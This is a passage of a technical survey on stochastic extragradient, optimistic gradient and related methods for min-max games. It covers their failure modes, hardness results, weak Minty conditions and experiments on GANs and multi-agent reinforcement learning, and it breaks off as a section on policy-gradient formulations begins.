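The noise variance of 5σ² computed earlier for the optimistic combination 2Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ applies to a single step. Over many steps the errors partly cancel, because the noise nₜ enters with weight 2 at step t and with weight −1 at the next step. After T steps they add up to

n₀ + n₁ + … + n_(T−2) + 2n_(T−1)

with variance (T + 3)σ², against Tσ² for plain steps. After 100 steps that is 103σ², not the 500σ² that independent errors of variance 5σ² would produce.

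The excess noise also displaces the point of the next gradient evaluation, but on xy this has little effect. With a constant step size, the expected squared distance of the stored parameters levels off at

σ²(1 + 3η²)/(1 − 3η²)

which is 1.06σ² for η = 0.1. Optimistic gradient thus has almost the same error as equal-step extragradient, and smaller steps don't remove it here either.

Processing the combined gradient can disturb the cancellation. Clipping may remove part of 2nₜ but leave the later −nₜ intact. If the combined gradient goes into Adam and noise dominates, Adam's estimate of the squared gradient rises fivefold, which shortens the steps by a factor of about 2.2.

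Optimistic gradient also benefits from a larger extrapolation step and a smaller real step. In Popov's form, the large extrapolation step adds its noise to the trial point wₜ, while the base point zₜ moves only by the small real steps. The base point is therefore the better one to evaluate and keep. Hsieh and colleagues observed similar benefits in experiments with a generalised optimistic method, provided they chose the output point suitably.

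### Sharing a batch between the two evaluations

Extragradient can use the same batch for the trial and the real step, or draw a new one for the real step. Gidel and colleagues suggested reusing the batch, reasoning that correlated errors should correct the oscillation better. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) argues similarly that two separate samples approximate the proximal step poorly unless the noise is tiny. The drawback of reusing the batch is that the trial point depends on it, so the same batch's gradient at that point is a biased estimate of F.

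A linear game shows when this bias helps. If batch i has the game Jacobian Jᵢ, the correction in an extragradient step is η²JⱼJᵢz, where batch i is used for the trial step and batch j for the real step. With separate batches, the correction averages to η²J²z, where J is the mean Jacobian. On xy this is −η²z, which pulls towards the origin. With a shared batch, the correction averages to η² times the mean of Jᵢ²z.

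- Suppose half the batches have interaction strength 1 + s and half have 1 − s. The shared correction averages −η²(1 + s²)z, a stronger pull.
- Suppose the batches agree on the interaction, but half add damping c and half add −c. The shared correction averages η²(c² − 1)z, which pushes outwards when c > 1.

Yoon and Loizou (2026), in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, ran both versions on games from this family. In one game, the method was unstable with a shared batch and converged with separate batches, and in another the reverse happened.

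A smaller real step reduces random noise but does not change the direction of the average correction, so it does not fix the problem with sharing a batch. Yoon and Loizou constructed a monotone game with a single solution on which shared-batch extragradient diverges with probability 1, even with the two step sizes described above. They also showed that sharing requires F to be Lipschitz on every sample. If only the average over samples is Lipschitz and the noise variance is bounded, the parameters can converge to a point that is not a solution, even when they are confined to a bounded set.

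Some published guarantees for shared batches also concern the average result of many runs, and a single run can behave very differently. A procedure that outputs (k, k) or (−k, −k) with equal probability at step k has an average of (0, 0), the solution of xy, but every run goes to infinity.

### Larger batches and decreasing steps

Making the batch b times as large divides both σ² and the level at which R settles in the game xy by b. The error disappears entirely only if the batch keeps growing. In *Solving Stochastic Variational Inequalities without the Bounded Variance Assumption*, Alacaoglu and Kim (2026) make the batch size at step k proportional to k log(k + 1). Reaching an expected gradient norm of ε then takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the norm takes about 16 times as many samples.

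When both extragradient steps decrease together, the last iterate converges under a stricter condition, which is that F(z) · (z − z*) is positive for every solution z* and every z that is not a solution. On xy this product is always zero. Without the condition, the usual guarantees are for the average iterate, and many assume that the noise variance has a fixed upper bound. That bound fails on an unbounded bilinear game if each batch has its own interaction matrix, because the noise then grows with distance from the solution. In this setting, Yoon and Loizou proved that the average converges with high probability when step sizes fall as 1/kᵅ with α between ½ and 1. At the common choice α = ½, even the average can diverge.

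The table assumes throughout that F is monotone and Lipschitz.

| Remedy | Further assumption | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, separate batches, averaging | Noise variance below a fixed bound | Average iterate |
| Equal decreasing steps | F(z) · (z − z*) > 0 away from solutions | Last iterate |
| Larger trial step, separate batches | Variance grows at most with squared distance | Last iterate |
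| Shared batch, equal steps | F Lipschitz on every sample, bounded parameters | Average iterate |
| Growing batches | Variance grows at most with squared distance | Gradient norm at a randomly chosen iterate |

### Stable points that are not equilibria

Without monotonicity, a method can converge to the wrong kind of point even with exact gradients. At a local equilibrium, neither player can gain by making a small change alone. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, compared local equilibria with the stable points of plain and optimistic gradient steps, which attract nearby iterates. Under mild conditions and for small steps, every local equilibrium with no purely rotational direction is stable for plain steps, and every point that is stable for plain steps is also stable for optimistic ones. The converses are false,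 so both methods can also converge to points that are not local equilibria.

Their example of a stable point that is not a local equilibrium is the loss

−x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy

where x minimises and y maximises. At the origin, x could lower the loss by moving in either direction. But J has eigenvalues 0.55 and 0.2, so both plain and optimistic steps converge there. When x moves away, y follows, and the new y reverses the gradient of x. The generators that sat at a saddle of their own loss, described earlier, were in a similar position.

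Optimistic steps can also stabilise points that repel plain steps. For an eigenvalue pair a ± bi with small a, an optimistic or extragradient step changes the squared distance by a factor of about 1 − 2ηa − η²b². The point attracts whenever a exceeds −½ηb², so rotation can outweigh a weak repulsion. Take the loss

xy − ½εx² + ½εy²

with ε = 0.01. At the origin each player is at the worst point of its own loss, and the eigenvalues are −0.01 ± i. With η = 0.1, plain steps multiply the squared distance by 1.012 and optimistic steps eventually multiply it by 0.992. Below η = 0.02 the origin repels optimistic steps again. Symplectic gradient adjustment has a sign rule for such cases, but extragradient and optimistic gradient have nothing comparable, so a smaller step is the available safeguard.

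Daskalakis and Panageas measured how often this matters on a polynomial with one parameter per player, using 10,000 random starts. Plain steps reached the only local equilibrium from 78 percent of the starts and stable points that were not local equilibria from 19 percent. For optimistic steps, the shares were 35.4 and 54.8 percent. The remaining runs did not converge. In a second test, with five parameters per player and an equilibrium planted at the origin, optimistic steps reached the equilibrium from 87 percent of starts and plain steps from 79.3 percent. Because the two results conflict, neither shows how optimism affects the quality of the end point in a typical game.

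Extragradient can also stop at the wrong place if its trial step lands exactly where F is zero. The real step then has zero length, although F at the stored parameters may be large. This happens on a quadratic loss with curvature a when η = 1/a. Measuring the gradient norm at the stored parameters, rather than at the trial point, detects the problem.

### Cycles that attract the corrected methods too

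On xy, orbits exist at every radius and none of them attracts its neighbours, which is why a tiny inward correction is enough to break them. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed that a small change to the game can create an orbit that does attract. Their loss is

xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴)

with a small ε > 0. In the continuous flow, half the squared distance changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Averaged over a circle of radius r, this is ε(½r² − ⅜r⁴), which is positive inside the circle r² = 4/3 and negative outside it. The flow therefore approaches that circle from both sides.

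Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher proved that simultaneous steps, alternating steps, extragradient and optimistic gradient all converge to such a cycle with high probability if they start near it, the step sizes are small enough and decreasing, and the noise has bounded variance. The corrected updates differ from a plain step by an amount that shrinks with the step size η, so all four methods follow the same flow as η goes to zero.

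A constant step size η changes the outcome because extragradient then adds an inward pull proportional to η. For small η and ε, the cycle moves to about r² = (4/3)(1 − η/ε). Once η exceeds ε, the cycle vanishes and the run converges to the origin, where y is at a local minimum of the quantity the y-player is trying to maximise. Removing the cycle doesn't improve the outcome, because this game has no local equilibrium to converge to.

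In their other example, a stable point exists, but the methods are unlikely to find it. The loss is

x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), where φ(u) = ¼u² − ½u⁴ + ⅙u⁶

F is zero near (0.08, 0.4), and this point attracts runs that start close to it. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher treat it as the desirable solution, although it is not a local equilibrium, because y could raise the loss by moving in either direction. An unstable cycle surrounds the point, and an attracting cycle lies further out. Noisy runs that start outside the unstable cycle are very unlikely to reach the point. Averaging the iterates makes them stop at a point where F is not zero. Second-order methods and Adam also failed on both games, and some adaptive methods tended towards points where the minimising and maximising roles were reversed. Both examples have only two parameters, and Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher leave open whether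 such cycles occur in large networks.

### What the impossibility and hardness results rule out

In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) proved that no update rule always finds a good point in general games, even with exact gradients. He set two modest requirements. The method may stop only where F is zero, and it must avoid strict maxima, which are points where S is negative definite and both players gain by moving in any direction. He then constructed a two-player game in which both losses grow without limit far from the origin and the only zero of F is a strict maximum. Any method that meets both requirements must cycle in this game or send both losses to infinity.

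A simpler zero-sum game shows why. Player x minimises and y maximises

xy − ½x² + ½y² + ¼x⁴ − ¼y⁴

Under the continuous flow, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴. This rate is positive when the distance is between 0 and 1, and negative when it is above √2. The flow ends up in the ring between those radii, where F is never zero, so it keeps moving. Letcher proved that if the step sizes and the consensus weight are small enough, extragradient, optimistic gradient, consensus optimization, symplectic gradient adjustment and competitive gradient descent all stay bounded without converging on this game, from almost every starting point. With larger values, some of them converge to the strict maximum.

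It follows that no single number can measure progress in every game. If a method meets Letcher's requirements and stays bounded on these games, no continuous quantity with a lower bound can fall at every step until the method stops. A rising gradient norm therefore doesn't prove that an implementation is faulty. Adding a good point to the game doesn't restore the guarantee either, because the region from which runs reach it can be arbitrarily small. The theorem doesn't rule out convergence in games whose good points attract runs from large regions, and Letcher considers it open whether image generators and multi-agent reinforcement learning are among them.

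*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies the time needed to find a point where neither player can improve by more than ε within a distance δ. Such a point always exists if the parameters lie in a bounded convex set and δ is below √(2ε/L), but finding one is PPAD-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Computing Nash equilibria in general games is also PPAD-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for either problem.

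Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a bound without any assumption about PPAD. Any method that uses only losses and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, 1/ε, L and the largest slope of the loss. By contrast, for a single loss, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of queries proportional to L/ε.

Their proof used tied constraints, where one player's allowed moves depend on the other's position. Two networks with separate weights have no such constraints, so it was unclear whether the result was relevant to them. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, removed that doubt by proving PPAD-hardness when the only constraint is that each parameter lies between 0 and 1. When the constraints are tied and differ between the players, the problem is hard even for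 a bilinear loss, according to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024).

Because δ is so small in this definition, interior points where F is zero also count as solutions, including bad ones. The hardness therefore applies to finding any point where projected gradient steps stop. No polynomial-time method can do this for all smooth games unless every PPAD problem has one. The hard games are deliberately constructed, so the result does not show that a particular pair of networks is hard to train.

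### Weaker conditions that still suffice

Monotonicity compares F at every pair of points. Many convergence proofs need only a comparison with one solution z*, which is called a Minty solution if

F(z) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for all z

For example, let x minimise and y maximise

½log(1 + x²) + xy − ½log(1 + y²)

Each player's own loss has negative curvature where that player's parameter exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the game is not monotone. But F(z) · z equals x²/(1 + x²) + y²/(1 + y²), which is never negative, so the origin is a Minty solution. It is also a Nash equilibrium and the only zero of F. The proof for noisy extragradient with a larger trial step covers this game too, because it requires only that every solution be a Minty solution.

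Diakonikolas and colleagues weakened the condition further in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020), motivated by the hardness of the general problem. Their weak Minty condition allows a limited push away from z*:

F(z) · (z − z*) ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖² for all z

Negative comonotonicity requires the same kind of bound for every pair of points:

(F(z) − F(w)) · (z − w) ≥ −ρ‖F(z) − F(w)‖²

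Setting w to a solution in the negative comonotonicity condition gives the weak Minty condition, which is therefore more general. *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) reports a 1/√T rate for the gradient norm under weak Minty for EG+, an extragradient variant whose real step is shorter than its trial step. *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2022) shows that optimistic gradient reaches the same rate with one new gradient per step. *Convergence of Proximal Point and Extragradient-Based Methods Beyond Monotonicity* (2022) gives last-iterate guarantees for both methods under negative comonotonicity.

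The earlier game xy − ½εx² + ½εy² shows why a shorter real step helps. With trial step τ and real step η, the squared distance changes by a factor of about 1 + 2ηε − 2ητ + η², so the method converges once τ exceeds ε + ½η. If the two steps are equal, they must exceed 2ε. With a short real step, the same trial step can overcome nearly twice the repulsion.

That game satisfies both conditions with ρ = ε/(1 + ε²), so for small ε the theorems guarantee convergence to the origin, even though it is the worst point for both players. A weak Minty solution is only a zero of F that a suitable method can reach, and it need not be a good outcome for either player.

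Other games that satisfy the condition have better solutions. Changing 0.45 to 1.5 in the second loss of Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher and keeping both parameters between −2 and 2 leaves only one stationary point, near (1.311, 1.476). *Beyond first-order methods for non-convex non-concave min-max optimization* (2023) verified numerically that this point is a weak Minty solution, and the curvatures there make it a local equilibrium. The von Neumann ratio game, a small two-agent problem, is closer to reinforcement learning. According to *Semi-Anchored Multi-Step Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Composite Minimax Problems* (2021), it satisfies the weak Minty condition but neither the Minty condition nor comonotonicity.

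Later work has enlarged the range of ρ and relaxed the assumptions about noise. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, introduced an extragradient variant with adaptive step sizes that converges on weak Minty games where many existing methods provably end in cycles. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) notes that most methods for such games need growing batches when gradients are noisy. *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size* (2023) removed that need but still assumes a fixed bound on the noise variance.

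Alacaoglu and Kim dropped the fixed bound in three methods. The first uses growing batches and allows ρ up to 1/(12L). The second allows ρ up to 1/L, the largest range known, but needs an inner loop at each step. The third uses three sampled gradients per step and allows ρ up to about 1/(16L), but it must evaluate the same random sample at different parameters.

It is difficult to know in advance whether a network game meets any of these conditions. *On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2025) derives conditions under which a Minty solution must exist, but these start from the existence of a solution to a related problem. After a run has settled at w*, a developer can at least look for violations. At each saved checkpoint w, compute

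−F(w) · (w − w*)/‖F(w)‖²

using large batches. The largest value is a lower bound on ρ for that end point. If it exceeds 1/L, none of these theorems covers the run. A small value is only weak support, since the condition has to hold everywhere, not just along one path.

### What a settled run shows

A corrected run that stops moving has not necessarily reached an equilibrium. The schedule may have stopped it, because a decaying learning rate brings any run to rest. To check, one can hold the learning rate constant for a while and estimate ‖F‖ at the stored parameters from two independent batches.

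If F is close to zero, plain simultaneous steps from a slightly displaced copy of the pair can show whether the correction was holding the pair at a repelling point. The test compares two runs, the second with half the step size. On xy, the growth per step in the logarithm of the distance from the point falls to a quarter, because it comes entirely from the finite step size. If the growth only halves, the point itself repels. This comparison requires low noise and a displacement small enough for F to be nearly linear.

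A point that passes this test may still not be an equilibrium, as the example with eigenvalues 0.55 and 0.2 shows. The direct check is to freeze one player and train the other from the end point, then swap roles. If the trained player clearly gains on fresh samples in either case, the point is not an equilibrium. If neither player gains, the pair may be at a local equilibrium, but a longer search or a different starting point could still find a better response.

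Even a true equilibrium can be useless. In the game of Juneja and colleagues, suppose the checker labels every step incorrect and the generator always plants an error. The checker is always right, and the generator scores 0, the most it can get against this checker. Neither can gain by changing alone, yet the checker cannot distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. Only a test outside the game, such as the checker's accuracy on a fixed set of correct and incorrect steps, would reveal this.

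## What the corrected updates achieved in neural networks

Researchers have tested the corrected updates mainly on image generators and usually inside Adam or a similar optimizer. The convergence theorems don't cover that combination, so its value has to be judged from experiments.

### Corrections inside Adam

For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

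m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam moves each parameter by −ηs, where η is the learning rate and s = m/√v. Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The full version adds a small constant ε to the denominator and corrects the averages during the first few steps. The coefficient β₁ sets the momentum.

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, introduced Optimistic Adam, which extrapolates the rescaled step:

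wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(2sₜ − sₜ₋₁)

Gidel and colleagues proposed ExtraAdam, in which both steps of extragradient are Adam steps and both gradients enter the running averages. A variant, PastExtraAdam, needs less computation because it reuses a stored gradient for the trial step. They give no convergence proof for either.

Proofs that track the distance to the equilibrium need a fixed measure of distance, but dividing by √v changes that measure whenever v changes. If v were constant, the division would only rescale each parameter. The steps also don't shrink when the gradient does. In the extreme case β₁ = β₂ = 0, s is the sign of the gradient, so every parameter moves by η at each step. On xy, these signs stay the same within a quadrant, so both corrections have no effect except where the path crosses an axis.

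With exact gradients, a slowly changing v can even reduce rotation. While a pair circles on xy, the player moving towards its equilibrium value has a growing gradient. Its v lags behind, so its steps are longer than those of the player moving away. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, derived the combined effect of momentum and rescaling. When gradients are much larger than √ε, the outward drift is proportional to

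(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)

For β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.9 this is 3 − 19 = −16, so the drift is inward. But close to the equilibrium, ε dominates the denominator and the inward drift disappears. Feng and colleagues proved that Adam never converges to the equilibrium of a bilinear game, whatever its settings.

Mini-batch noise also removes the inward effect. If the noise is much larger than the gradient, v mostly reflects the noise and barely changes with the rotation. If √v is treated as a constant and absorbed into η, each step on xy multiplies the squared distance by the following factors, for small η.

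| β₁ | Adam | Optimistic Adam | ExtraAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + η² | 1 − η² | 1 − η² |
| 0.5 | 1 + 3η² | 1 + η² | 1 + 0.33η² |
| 0.9 | 1 + 19η² | 1 + 17η² | 1 + 8.5η² |

Momentum delays the gradient, which pushes the pair outwards. Optimistic Adam pulls inwards only when β₁ is below ⅓, and ExtraAdam only when it is below about 0.41. At β₁ = ½ the delay exactly cancels the extrapolation, because mₜ = ½mₜ₋₁ + ½gₜ, so 2mₜ − mₜ₋₁ = gₜ. Optimistic Adam is then nearly the same as Adam without momentum. Adding a correction but leaving β₁ at 0.9 removes little of the outward push.

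Lowering β₁ is therefore worth trying before any correction. In the penalised game with eigenvalues 0.1 ± i, Feng and colleagues' stability condition limits η/√ε, Adam's effective step size near the equilibrium. The limit rises from 0.011 at β₁ = 0.9 to 0.067 at 0.5, 0.198 at 0 and 0.55 at −0.5. Feng and colleagues also trained convolutional and residual image generators on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two data sets of small photographs. Lowering β₁ and raising β₂ each gave smaller gradients, and runs with smaller gradients tended to produce better images.

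### The first experiments, 2017 and 2018

Mescheder and colleagues first tested consensus optimization on a ring of eight two-dimensional Gaussians. Both players were networks with four hidden layers of 16 units, trained for 20,000 steps with RMSProp, which rescales gradients as Adam does but has no momentum by default. With simultaneous steps, the generator jumped from one Gaussian to another. Consensus optimization with γ = 10 converged smoothly to all eight and moved the eigenvalues away from the imaginary axis, as the theory predicts.

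They then trained image generators on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces. They measured quality on CIFAR-10 with the inception score, which is high when a pretrained classifier is confident about each generated image and the labels vary across images. With three convolutional layers, consensus optimization did slightly better than alternating steps, and with four layers it did much better. But the networks differed, because only the baseline had batch normalization, which standardises the activations within each batch. Consensus optimization struggled on the standard network with batch normalization, and it became less stable as networks got deeper.

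Balduzzi and colleagues also tested symplectic gradient adjustment on mixtures of Gaussians. Such tests show whether a method can keep a generator from jumping between clusters, but their networks and data are far smaller than a practical image generator's.

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues generated 40,000 DNA sequences of six nucleotides from a known distribution, so they could measure how far each trained generator's distribution was from the true one. They trained 50 models for each optimizer and learning rate. When they selected the checkpoint and learning rate with the lowest discriminator loss on held-out data, optimistic gradient descent beat plain gradient descent and its variants with momentum or adaptive step sizes. When they kept the final model instead, Optimistic Adam did best.

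The optimistic gradient method worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. The proposed explanation is that extra discriminator steps make the generator's next gradient harder to predict. On CIFAR-10, Optimistic Adam with one discriminator step also achieved a higher inception score than Adam with either one or five, and it used a third as many gradient computations per generator update as five-step Adam.

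### Five optimizers on CIFAR-10

Gidel and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. They trained a small convolutional network (DCGAN) and a residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, a batch size of 64 and 500,000 generator updates. They used β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.9 for all methods and searched over learning rates separately for each.

Their discriminators used a Wasserstein loss, which compares average scores on real and generated images and requires a limit on how steeply those scores can change. Either weight clipping or a gradient penalty imposed this limit. The table gives the mean inception scores and, for the ResNet, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares classifier features of real and generated images. Lower FID is better. The second column counts each player's gradients separately.

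| Optimizer | Gradients per generator update | DCGAN, clipping | DCGAN, penalty | ResNet, penalty | ResNet FID | ResNet FID, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous | 2 | 6.05 | 6.00 | 7.51 | 23.7 | 21.9 |
| Adam, five discriminator steps | 6 | 5.45 | 6.25 | 7.57 | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| PastExtraAdam | 2 | 5.98 | 6.27 | 7.84 | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Optimistic Adam | 2 | 5.74 | – | 7.98 | 18.9 | 16.9 |
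| ExtraAdam | 4 | 6.38 | 6.22 | 7.90 | 19.4 | 16.8 |

The fairest comparison at equal compute is between simultaneous Adam and Optimistic Adam, which needs no extra gradients. Optimistic Adam improved FID from 23.7 to 18.9 on the ResNet but worsened the inception score from 6.05 to 5.74 on the DCGAN with clipping. ExtraAdam improved on simultaneous Adam in every column, but used twice as many gradients. It used a third fewer gradients than five-step Adam and did better in every column except the DCGAN with the penalty. There the two scores are within one standard deviation of each other, although Gidel and colleagues found that ExtraAdam trained significantly faster.

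At β₁ = 0.5, Optimistic Adam is close to Adam without momentum, so some of its advantage on the ResNet may come from removing momentum rather than from the optimistic correction. Comparing it with Adam at β₁ = 0 would distinguish the two.

The corrections also made the results more consistent across seeds. The standard deviation of the ResNet's FID was 2.8 for simultaneous Adam, 0.7 for five-step Adam and 0.15 for ExtraAdam. But the table reports each run's best score, not the score of its last iterate, so a run that kept circling could have reached a good score at some point.

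The last column uses an exponential moving average of the generator's weights with a decay of 0.9999, which covers roughly the last 10,000 updates. This improved FID for every optimizer. It avoids much of the problem with weight averaging described earlier because the networks being averaged lie close together. Averaging over the whole run raised ExtraAdam's inception score to 8.47, above the previous best published score of 8.2, but it worsened Optimistic Adam's FID from 18.9 to 21.2, and Gidel and colleagues noticed that such averages produced blurrier images.

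*Adaptive and Universal Algorithms for Variational Inequalities with Optimal Convergence* (2020) reused the ResNet experiment to test a different rescaling. Its method, AdaPEG-Adam, sets step sizes from the difference between successive gradients rather than the gradient itself, so a large but steady gradient no longer shortens the steps. The experiment compared AdaPEG-Adam with ExtraAdam and Optimistic Adam over five runs each, but not with plain Adam.

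### Damping the discriminator instead

A penalty on the discriminator can stop the circling without any change to the update rule. In a simple example, the generator outputs a single number x, the real data are always 0, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope y. Up to sign, the Wasserstein loss is xy. Penalising the squared slope adds ½γy² to the discriminator's loss. This damps only the discriminator, but both players converge. The augmented Lagrangian penalty also damped one player, and it gave J the same eigenvalues, which are 0.5 ± 0.87i for γ = 1.

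With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the penalty on the discriminator's slope reduces the distance to the equilibrium to a thousandth in about 147 steps, compared with 1,390 for extragradient and 70 for consensus optimization, which damps both players. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* shows that, in the same example, the consensus weight γ sets the real part of the eigenvalues directly, while the discriminator penalty contributes half as much. The penalty doesn't move the equilibrium because the best discriminator there has zero slope.

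Gidel and colleagues used a different penalty, which pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1. In the one-number example, it pushes a nearly flat discriminator away from the equilibrium. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues saw this effect in a similar game, where the generator had to learn the mean of a distribution. The penalty narrowed the cycles of plain gradient descent but did not remove them. Extra discriminator steps narrowed them most, and optimistic gradient converged.

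Even the gradient penalty reduced the advantage of the corrected updates on the DCGAN. With weight clipping, ExtraAdam's inception score was 0.33 above the better of the two Adam baselines. With the penalty, five-step Adam caught up, and with averaging over the whole run it scored 6.51 to ExtraAdam's 6.35. On the ResNet, the corrected methods kept their lead with the penalty.

Mescheder and colleagues tested the idea by removing the consensus term from the generator's loss and keeping it in the discriminator's. This version trained the standard network with batch normalization, where full consensus optimization failed. On the other networks it usually did worse than full consensus optimization, and after they added a fully connected layer to the discriminator, it failed on one network that the full method could train. Damping the discriminator thus accounts for only part of the benefit of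 consensus optimization.

### A control-theory correction for StyleGAN2

Feng and colleagues report that most studies of adversarial image generators use Adam, citing examples from 2017 to 2023. In *Controlled-Minimax*, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) tried to improve on standard training by applying a feedback rule from control theory to the training of StyleGAN2-ada, a generator for high-resolution images. After seven days of training, their best settings lowered FID from 3.37 to 2.91 on CIFAR-10, from 10.48 to 8.18 on photographs of cats, and from 7.81 to 5.46 on faces.

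It is doubtful that these gains came from cancelling rotation. For a loss f that x minimises and y maximises, their update is

x ← x − η(1 − λ)∇ₓf + ηβ∇ᵧf

y ← y + η(1 − λ)∇ᵧf + ηβ∇ₓf

The added terms pair each weight in one network with the weight at the same position in the other. Symplectic gradient adjustment multiplies the opponent's gradient by the game's actual mixed derivatives, whereas this rule uses the same fixed pairing in every game. The added terms pull both players towards the equilibrium when the loss is −xy, as in the one-number test, but push both away when it is xy. In two large networks the pairing of weights is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the terms to oppose the rotation.

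The changes to the gradients are also very small. The best result on faces used λ = 0.01 and β = 0.001, which shrinks a player's own gradient by 1 percent and adds 0.1 percent of the opponent's. An optimizer that rescales gradients, such as Adam, would cancel the 1 percent reduction. So small a change seems unlikely to lower FID by 30 percent.

Of the 27 settings tried across the three data sets, 25 beat the baseline. But each data set has only one baseline score, and the reported ranges describe fluctuations during the last day of training, not differences between seeds. One poor baseline run per data set could produce the same pattern. A convincing test would repeat the baseline with several seeds and include Optimistic Adam or ExtraAdam.

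### Lookahead in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is closer to debate training, because the agents learn from rewards for sampled actions. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sidahmed and Chavdarova, 2024) compared Adam, extragradient and lookahead in four small games. It used two standard algorithms, MADDPG and MATD3, in which each agent has an actor network that chooses its actions and a critic network that estimates its future reward. During training, the critics can see every agent's observations and actions. The agents trained for 60,000 episodes, with 5 to 10 seeds.

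After every k ordinary steps, Sidahmed and Chavdarova applied lookahead's partial move to all actors and critics at the same time, because averaging one player before another would no longer oppose their joint rotation. They also nested the averaging, for example with an inner average every 10 episodes and an outer one every 1,000. Lookahead adds negligible overhead because it stores copies of the weights but needs no additional gradients.

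In rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, the equilibrium is to choose every action equally often, so the distance to it can be measured exactly. Averaged over 10 seeds, agents trained with Adam eventually moved away from the equilibrium, while those trained with lookahead ended close to it. On rock-paper-scissors, extragradient did only slightly better than Adam, and three nested levels of lookahead gave the best balance between speed and stability.

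The rewards did not show this difference. Some agents trained with Adam repeated a few actions and kept tying with each other, so their rewards levelled off as if training had converged, even though a better opponent could easily have exploited them. The lookahead agents mixed their actions almost evenly, but their rewards did not level off.

In the toy game xy, lookahead can make much more progress than extragradient when the learning rate is small. At η = 0.001, half a lap takes about 3,142 plain steps. Moving halfway back to the starting point then leaves less than 0.1 percent of the original distance to the equilibrium. Over the same 3,142 steps, extragradient reduces the distance by only 0.16 percent. Even with a poorly matched k = 100, lookahead converges about 24 times as fast as extragradient and uses half as many gradients. Nesting lookahead helps when the speed of rotation is unknown,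 because each level suits a different speed.

The results in the two larger games are less clear. In a chase between two predators and a faster prey, predators trained with Adam earned an average reward of 2.99 against prey trained with Adam, while predators trained with lookahead earned 7.41. This gap is substantial, since the standard deviations over five seeds were about 1.7. Training the prey with lookahead lowered the Adam predators' reward only to 2.14, a drop smaller than one standard deviation. These figures are for the chase according to the paper's text, but for the other game according to the results caption.

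The other game is physical deception, in which two agents try to keep an adversary from learning which of two landmarks is the target. Sidahmed and Chavdarova treat an adversary win rate of 0.5 as the sign of equilibrium.

| Optimizer | Adversary's win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Extragradient | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Lookahead | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Lookahead with extragradient | 0.51 | 0.14 |

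All four means lie within one standard deviation of 0.5, so the experiment doesn't separate the methods. A win rate of 0.5 also wouldn't prove equilibrium, since two equally poor teams can produce it.

Sidahmed and Chavdarova note that earlier work on image generators found a similar ranking, with only slight gains from extragradient and larger ones from lookahead. They therefore recommend lookahead with several levels for strongly competitive games.

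### Which runs gained most

ExtraAdam beat a tuned baseline most clearly on the ResNet with a gradient penalty and on the DCGAN without one. On the DCGAN with the penalty, a tuned baseline with extra discriminator steps did just as well. The corrections are thus most likely to help if the current baseline uses simultaneous steps or if regularization leaves the game weakly damped.

The corrected updates may also help a developer who can do only limited tuning. Gidel and colleagues found that ExtraAdam was less sensitive to the learning rate than five-step Adam. Its best learning rates were 2.5 to 5 times those of the other methods. These larger steps also strengthen its correction, because the inward pull grows with the step size.

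The effect of batch size is uncertain. In theory, large batches should help because they reduce gradient noise, and Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues found in their mean-learning game that optimistic gradient stayed stable with sampled gradients only if the batch was reasonably large. But the ResNet gains came at a batch size of 64. Comparing Adam with a corrected version at several batch sizes, tuning β₁ and the learning rate each time, would show how much of the benefit depends on noise.

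## Writing the corrections as policy-gradient updates

A policy gradient depends on the probability the model assigns to each text and on the reward that text receives against the current opponent. An optimistic update can therefore extrapolate the whole gradient, the model's logits or only the rewards. All three give the same update in the simplest games, but they differ in the computing resources they need and in how well they work with the usual optimizers for language models.

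### Three quantities to extrapolate

A softmax policy gives output a the probability π(a), proportional to exp(θ(a)), where the numbers θ(a) are its logits. Let rₜ(a) be the expected reward of output a against the opponent at step t, and r̄ₜ the average of these rewards under πₜ. The policy gradient for the logit θ(a) is

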